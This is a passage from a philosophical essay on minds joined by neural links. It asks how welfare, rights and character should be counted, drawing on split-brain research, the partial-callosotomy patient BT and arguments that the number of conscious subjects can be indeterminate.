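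Credit also depends on how the help came about. If Ben asked for the link because he was frightening his children, he deserves credit for that decision, much like a drinker who hands over the car keys before a party. He has shown foresight and concern for his children, but not yet patience. If he later stays calm with the link off, Anna's help has worked like a good upbringing, and people usually get credit for virtues they owe to good parents. The same reasoning applies to vices. If Anna's rage spreads to Ben and he shouts at a waiter, the shouting is poor evidence about Ben's character, unless he enjoys it and seeks it out again.

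Intellectual virtues raise a similar problem. *Socializing Virtue Epistemology* (2025) discusses how "epistemic outsourcing", or leaving intellectual work to others, challenges theories that treat such virtues as belonging to individuals. Dennett describes an example from Michael Gazzaniga's research on split-brain patients. A patient feels a pencil in a bag with the left hand and has to name it. Only the right hemisphere can tell what that hand is holding, and only the left can speak, but pain reaches both. Sometimes the hand presses the pencil's point into its own palm, which lets the left hemisphere know that the object is sharp. The left hemisphere then starts guessing, and the right signals with a smile when a guess is close.

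If the patient is one subject, that subject has been ingenious. If there are two, the silent one has been ingenious, and the one that announces the answer has mostly been taking its hints. In that case, listeners who heard only the answer would praise the wrong mind. This mistake would be easy to make with connected minds in general, because the mind that speaks may not be the one that did the work.

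### Are ordinary characters already divided?

Situationists such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that people have characters of the traditional kind. They draw on psychological research to argue that what people do depends much more on their circumstances than on broad, stable traits like honesty. Sebo thinks that most people's dispositions are messy and change slightly many times a day. If so, a gap of ten percentage points between a day self and a night self may not be unusual. Plenty of people are probably more truthful with their friends than on their expenses claims, and it would be odd to say that they have a separate character for each situation.

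Baddorf and McKay note that almost everyone in this debate thinks individual traits are less broad and less stable than people ordinarily assume. They infer that a group's traits can be as legitimate as an individual's without being very broad or stable. The same lower standard would help a night self qualify as having virtues. But the inference works only if individuals have virtues, which Baddorf and McKay assume. A thoroughgoing situationist could use the same evidence to deny that persons, their parts or groups have virtues.

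Even on the lower standard, a difference in conduct between day and night doesn't show that there are two characters. Sebo says the day self is more trustworthy "when sober", so drink might explain the whole gap. One could check by keeping the night self sober for an evening and giving the day self alcohol. If both selves are less honest when drunk and equally honest when sober, there is one character, which drink makes ten points less honest. If the night self lies just as often when sober and the day self stays as truthful when drunk, the difference lies in the selves. The poet and the punk who share a body would presumably prove to have two characters, since they began as two people with different ideas of how to live.

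## How do the answers change when minds are only partly connected?

The poet and the punk started out as two people, so it is fairly easy to say that they have two characters. Other connected minds would be harder to classify, because they might be linked too closely to be plainly two minds but not closely enough to be plainly one. A link might also join only some faculties, run in only one direction, or work only some of the time. How welfare, rights and character change in such cases depends partly on how much connection it takes to make one mind.

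### A centimetre of fibres

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a man known as BT, who had brain surgery for epilepsy at 22. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum, which would have left him with a split brain, but stopped early because an artery in the area was becoming congested. About a centimetre of fibres remained at the back (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*).

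Anatomists associate these fibres with vision. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) therefore expected BT to combine what his two hemispheres saw, but not what his two hands felt. They compared him with three patients who had no corpus callosum left. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger on one hand, and the patient had to indicate the matching finger on the other. BT was right 10 times out of 10. The others were right 3 times out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, although all three did well when they could answer with the touched hand. One of them insisted she felt nothing when she had an object in her left hand, yet that hand could show exactly where someone had touched it.

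BT's brain scans were also surprisingly normal. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. Only the complete cuts widely disrupted this coordination between the hemispheres. According to PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the patterns in BT and another patient with a partial cut were nearly identical to those of healthy people.

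The behavioural study tested only one man, BT, in a small number of trials, and not every test clearly separated him from the others. He named four out of five objects in his left hand, and one of the patients with a complete cut named three. Earlier patients who kept only this part of the corpus callosum had some deficits when researchers tested them within months of surgery. BT was tested about six years after his, so his brain may have had time to reroute its signals. Nobody tested him early enough to know. *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* compared scans of 22 patients before and after such surgery, and the few researchers followed for several years showed no evidence of recovery.

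Bekir and colleagues suggest that the brain may need a minimum number of fibres to reorganise itself. But the results would fit just as well if this ability rose steeply and smoothly between no fibres and a centimetre of them. We also don't know what crosses BT's remaining fibres. When he names a spoon in his left hand, his left hemisphere might be getting the feel of the spoon or only the idea of one. Michael Miller, a psychologist who worked on both studies, still thinks it is an open question whether unified consciousness is all or nothing.

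BT is also a poor guide to what would happen if surgeons linked two people, because a thin link may be enough to keep one mind together but not to join two. His hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation. The Hogan twins also have a bridge between their brains, yet they are still two people with different tastes. One likes ketchup and the other doesn't.

### Could there be an indefinite number of subjects?

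Suppose surgeons joined Anna's whole brain to Ben's, one neural connection at a time, until there was plainly a single subject. Roelofs devised a case like this, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that there are only four things to say about it:

1. The number of subjects is the same throughout.
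2. There were never any subjects.
3. The number drops from two to one at a particular connection.
4. The change is gradual, so that for part of the process there is no definite whole number of subjects.

Some panpsychists can accept the first option because they think every collection of matter is a subject, and people who deny that anything is conscious can accept the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the third because it would be strange if one more connection, which barely changes how the brains work, made the difference between one subject and two.

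Most theories of consciousness seem to allow for cases between one mind and several. On the global workspace theory, seven systems might share a workspace while divided into a group of three and a group of four. Some information would reach all seven, some only one group, and some just two systems. There need not be an exact point at which one workspace becomes two. Integrated Information Theory is an exception because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson count this against the theory.

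If the number of subjects is *indeterminate*, there is no fact about whether Anna and Ben are one subject or two, whereas if it is *intermediate*, there is a fact, but the number falls between one and two, such as 1.34. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that at least one of these is possible, and they admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system exactly 0.8 of a subject.

The main example in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) is a computer in orbit that exchanges signals with 200 robots on a planet. If the signals are slow and carry little information, there are 201 minds. If they are fast enough and reach deep into each system, there is one. In between, the robots and the computer constantly revise each other's judgements. If sixteen robots judge that a field of flowers is 50% blue and four judge that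 it is 70% blue, the computer might settle on 54% and send that back to all of them. If a robot plans to pick one flower and the computer plans for it to pick another, the robot follows the stronger plan, wherever it began. Calling this in-between case 101 minds would be misleading, because it is nothing like a crowd of 101 people. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare it to a complicated cloudscape, which a map describes better than a number does.

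The moral questions are as unclear as how many minds there are. If one robot makes a promise, the promise might bind only that robot or the whole system. If the robot throws itself into a volcano on the computer's instructions, this might be a suicide at someone else's command, or more like one person sacrificing a limb.

### Is being a subject all or nothing?

Many philosophers think the number of subjects must always be definite, because either there is something it is like to be a given being or there isn't. Intermediate cases are hard to imagine. For example, we can imagine one mind experiencing both the taste of cake and the warmth of tea, or two minds experiencing one each. If we try to imagine the taste and the warmth only partly together, we tend to imagine a fainter taste that is still fully together with the warmth.

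Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, much as Schechter did about split brains, that the demand is contradictory. Anyone who tries to imagine the two experiences brings them together in a single act of imagination, which the case rules out. This answers the objection well, but it gives no positive reason to think that partly unified experiences are possible.

They also argue that insisting on a whole number of minds leads to odd results. Suppose the 200 robots share 999,999 experiences, and each also has one of its own, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. A prankster then flicks a switch that turns the private experiences off. Anyone who insists on a whole number has to say either that the switch turned 200 minds into one, or that 200 minds remain with nothing in their experience to tell them apart.

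Brains might join suddenly, much as water freezes, and BT's case gives this idea a little support. But even freezing water passes through intermediate states if one looks closely enough, and there is no reason why every way of joining two minds should involve a sudden change. A better defence of whole numbers is that being experienced together may be a basic feature of reality, and that such features can't be vague. That would rule out an indeterminate number, but not a definite intermediate one. This defence also requires a view of consciousness that many people who trace consciousness to brain processes would reject.

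Schwitzgebel and Nelson have a strong case that borderline subjects are possible. But there might not be many of them, since two brains might pass through the middle of the process very quickly.

### Three ways for morality to change

As the link between Anna and Ben strengthens, the moral answers could change in three ways. On a *threshold* model, they have two welfares, two sets of rights and two characters until the link reaches a certain strength, and one of each after that. On a *sliding scale*, they gradually go from counting as two to counting as one. On a *faculty-by-faculty* model, which faculties the link joins matters more than its overall strength, so they might be jointly responsible for an action and still have entirely separate pains.

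Thresholds can be useful even when nothing important changes at the threshold itself. Eighteen is a reasonable voting age, though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve when they reach it. A court might similarly decide that two minds above a certain level of connection must sign contracts together, but this rule wouldn't show that their suffering changed at that level.

### Two coloured dots

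The following test of the threshold and the sliding scale adapts Schwitzgebel and Nelson's prankster's switch, but the test itself isn't theirs. Suppose Anna and Ben share everything they experience, including a pain with a badness of 10, except that Anna also sees a faint green dot and Ben a faint red one. Neither cares about the dots. Suppose too that value attaches only to whole experiences, as strong holism about valence implies.

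Anna's whole experience includes the green dot and Ben's includes the red one, so there are two bad experiences and the total is 20. When the dots fade, nothing distinguishes the two whole experiences, and the same brain activity produces both, so there is one bad experience and the total is 10. The total suffering has halved, though nobody feels any better. A doctor would have as strong a reason to remove the dots as to cure a stranger's separate pain of 10.

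People who count subjects face the same jump if the two subjects become one when the dots fade. People who count states avoid the jump if they think the pain is bad in itself, but they then lose the advantage of holism when Anna and Ben are otherwise separate.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss a similar collapse in the number of subjects. If we write down the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, then erase the 1 and the 4, both become {2, 3}. Two sets have become one, which isn't mysterious because little has changed on the page. That is a fair point about counting, but it doesn't help with value. A difference of 10 units is a reason to do something, and it is hard to see how two dots that nobody minds could provide such a reason.

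The following table shows the total suffering under each rule if each person suffers 10 throughout. On the sliding scale, the total is 10 × (2 − the proportion of each whole experience that the two people share).

| Rule | 1% shared | 50% shared | Everything but the dots | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count of whole experiences | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Threshold at 90% | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
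| Sliding scale | 19.9 | 15 | Just over 10 | 10 |

A holist can reply that two wholes that differ only by a dot are almost identical and count as one, so the total is 10 with or without the dots. This is right about the dots, but it doesn't remove the jump. As the link between Anna and Ben grows, their experiences must at some stage go from clearly different to almost identical. If this happens at an exact point, the reply is a threshold model, and the total drops from 20 to 10 there instead.

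If there is no exact point, the total will be indefinite for a while, as the number of subjects may be. Suppose a clinic could then treat either Anna and Ben or two strangers whose separate pains add up to 15. There might be no fact about which choice relieves more suffering. The clinic could adopt a policy of counting the shared pain as 15 too and tossing a coin, but that wouldn't establish how much pain there was.

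To judge whether two minds are almost identical, we also need a measure of which differences matter. If Anna believed the pain would stop in a minute and Ben believed it would never stop, they might differ in only that one belief out of a million and still suffer very differently.

The sliding scale removes the jump altogether but has a worse problem. Suppose Anna and Ben share half their experiences, and a doctor raises this to 90% by giving them shared awareness of a humming fan and other things that neither of them minds. The total falls from 15 to 11, though both are in as much pain as before. To avoid this, the scale would have to measure how much of the *badness* they share. But according to strong holism, the badness doesn't divide into parts that they could share one by one.

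Weak holism allows a smoother change. If the shared throbbing contains 2 units of badness and each person's own fears and memories contain 8, the total starts at 18, as in the earlier example. As the link joins these fears and memories one by one, the total falls to 10 in small steps. If the 8 units belong to the whole experience instead, the total stays at 18 until the two experiences become one, then drops by 8. The size of the drop is the amount of badness that belongs to the whole experience and not to any of its parts.

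### Sharing only sensations

Neither a threshold nor a scale of connection strength can reflect the kind of link two people have. A link that carries memories might be as strong as one that carries intentions but have quite different moral effects.

If Anna and Ben share only the sensations in her left hand, the most they share of their welfare is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of those sensations. Their rights and characters stay separate.

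Sharing a neutral sensation may affect duties without affecting welfare. If Ben sees what Anna sees, and a child falls into a canal in front of her, he knows about it as soon as she does. He may then have a duty to call for help. This duty is his own, not half of a joint one, and he can be blamed for ignoring it even if Anna has already jumped in.

### Sharing only memories

Suppose instead that Anna and Ben have separate experiences but share a single store of memories, so that either can recall what happened to the other. Each act of remembering still belongs to whoever does it. If Anna has a painful operation, only she suffers during it. If both remember it with horror the next day, there are two episodes of horror.

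Control over the store becomes joint. Anna shouldn't erase ten years of memories without Ben's agreement, even if all of them began as hers, because he may now rely on them. Their duties to other people stay mostly separate. If Anna promises to lend a friend some money, Ben may remember making the promise, but he didn't make it and doesn't owe the loan. But he knows about the promise, so he can't innocently help her spend the money on something else.

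Anna's and Ben's characters also stay separate, because two people can learn different lessons from the same past. Remembering Anna's cruelty to a classmate might make Ben kinder while Anna remains unashamed. Decades of remembering the same things might make them more alike, but they would usually still have two similar characters rather than one shared character. People who think psychological connectedness determines how many moral units there are will see Anna and Ben as closer to being one moral unit, although the two can still want different things tomorrow.

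### Sharing only intentions

A link that joined only intentions would affect responsibility most. Suppose Anna and Ben rob a shop, acting on a single intention that belongs to both of them. If each understood the plan and could have rejected it, each is fully to blame. They can also make a promise together, and the person they promise can hold either of them to it.

It would be different if the link worked like the robots' plans, with the stronger plan winning automatically. Ben might then carry out a plan he had no chance to consider. The intention would be in his mind and would move his body, but he wouldn't be responsible for it in the way Anna would be if she had considered it.

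If two minds share an intention but not their feelings, one may enjoy carrying out the plan while the other hates it. If achieving one's aims is good in itself, success might be a single benefit that they share, and state-counters would count it once. Their virtues stay mostly separate too. Anna and Ben might share an intention to visit a sick aunt, though Anna formed it out of love and Ben was thinking of the inheritance. They could still develop a joint habit, such as always finishing what they start, and a friend could rely on it without knowing what either of them was like alone.

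### One-way and intermittent links

If a single pain is Ben's as well as Anna's, it is fully his, so the sharing can't be one-way. Information or control, however, can flow in only one direction. For example, Ben might receive information about everything that happens in Anna's hand while nothing from his body reaches her.

Such a link gives them different duties. Anna has to consider how her carpentry affects Ben, and Ben has to be discreet about what he learns from her. A one-way link for intentions would be much more dangerous, because it would let Anna use Ben's body as a tool. If he couldn't resist, she would be responsible for what he did, and his good behaviour would be evidence of her character instead of his. She would also violate his rights, unless he had agreed to it and could stop it.

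If two people's link for sensations works only on Tuesdays, their welfare is fairly easy to assess, since one can work out what they share on Tuesdays and treat the other days as usual. Duties are harder, because they can apply while the link is off. If Anna needs a tooth out and the link covers her jaw, she should avoid Tuesdays, when the other person would feel the pain too, and that duty applies when she books the appointment on a Friday. A promise the two make together while linked also still binds them the next morning.

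A strong but intermittent link would be a particular problem for the threshold model. If Anna and Ben were above the threshold every Tuesday and below it every Wednesday, they would have one vote in an election held on a Tuesday and two in an election held on a Wednesday. It makes more sense to give lasting rights to the two people who persist through the week. Character lasts too, so an hour of shared calm tells us little about either of them. They might, however, have a stable tendency to be kind whenever they are linked, which would be useful to know for anyone meeting them then.

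### Links that spread

The faculty-by-faculty model gives the most sensible answers in these cases, but real links might not stay within one faculty. BT's remaining fibres seem to integrate touch as well as vision. If a link between two people spread in the same way, Anna and Ben might agree to share the feeling in one hand and find years later that they were also sharing plans. There is no evidence that this would happen between two separately developed brains, but the possibility is a good reason to reassess a link regularly rather than assume it carries only what its designers intended.

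Moral properties also depend on more than one faculty. A pain may be worse because of what someone remembers, and blame for an action depends on what the agent knew as well as what they intended. Applying the model therefore means working out what a particular right or virtue requires and checking whether the link between the minds supplies it, rather than considering each faculty separately.

### Several units at once

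If different questions have different answers for the same pair of minds, it may be a mistake to look for one correct unit of moral analysis. Sebo proposes using parts of people, whole people and groups as units at the same time, so the individual person would no longer be the default.

Sebo expects connected minds to change ethics much as globalisation changed the study of international relations. Scholars once explained world politics mainly through what nation states wanted and how they dealt with each other. As globalisation advanced, they began to think they also had to study local governments, international bodies and multinational companies, and then realised that these had been important all along. Similarly, people would first notice the parts and groups in unusual minds, and later see that ordinary people had always had conflicting selves and acted in groups.

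The comparison supports paying attention to more than one level, but explaining events is easier than deciding what to do. A historian can attribute a port's closure to a city council, a national government and a shipping company without ranking them, but someone deciding whether to close the port needs to know whose claim is stronger.

Suppose Anna and Ben share intentions and run a bakery together. Anna's day self wants to start work at five in the morning, and her night self wants to stay out late. Anna as a whole would be happier in another job. The pair, as a single agent, has promised a wedding cake for Saturday. Under Sebo's approach, we would consider all four, but in his talk he gives no rule for what to do when they conflict.

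State-counting helps with part of the problem. If the night self has a headache, that headache is also Anna's, and counting it once prevents her from gaining extra weight by having parts. Sebo's idea of fair compromise helps with another part, since the day self and the night self can bargain with each other. It is harder to see how the night self could bargain with Anna as a whole, because Anna's interests already include the night self's, which would then be represented on both sides.

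Governments sometimes deal with such conflicts by having different levels decide different questions, and connected minds could do the same. Anna and Ben might agree that the pair decides which orders to accept, that each of them decides how many hours to work, and that either may leave after three months' notice. The pair would then have to bake Saturday's cake, but couldn't stop Anna from changing jobs in the new year. An agreement like this protects only those who can help make it, so it wouldn't protect a baby born into a hive, or an octopus's arm if it turned out to have a mind.
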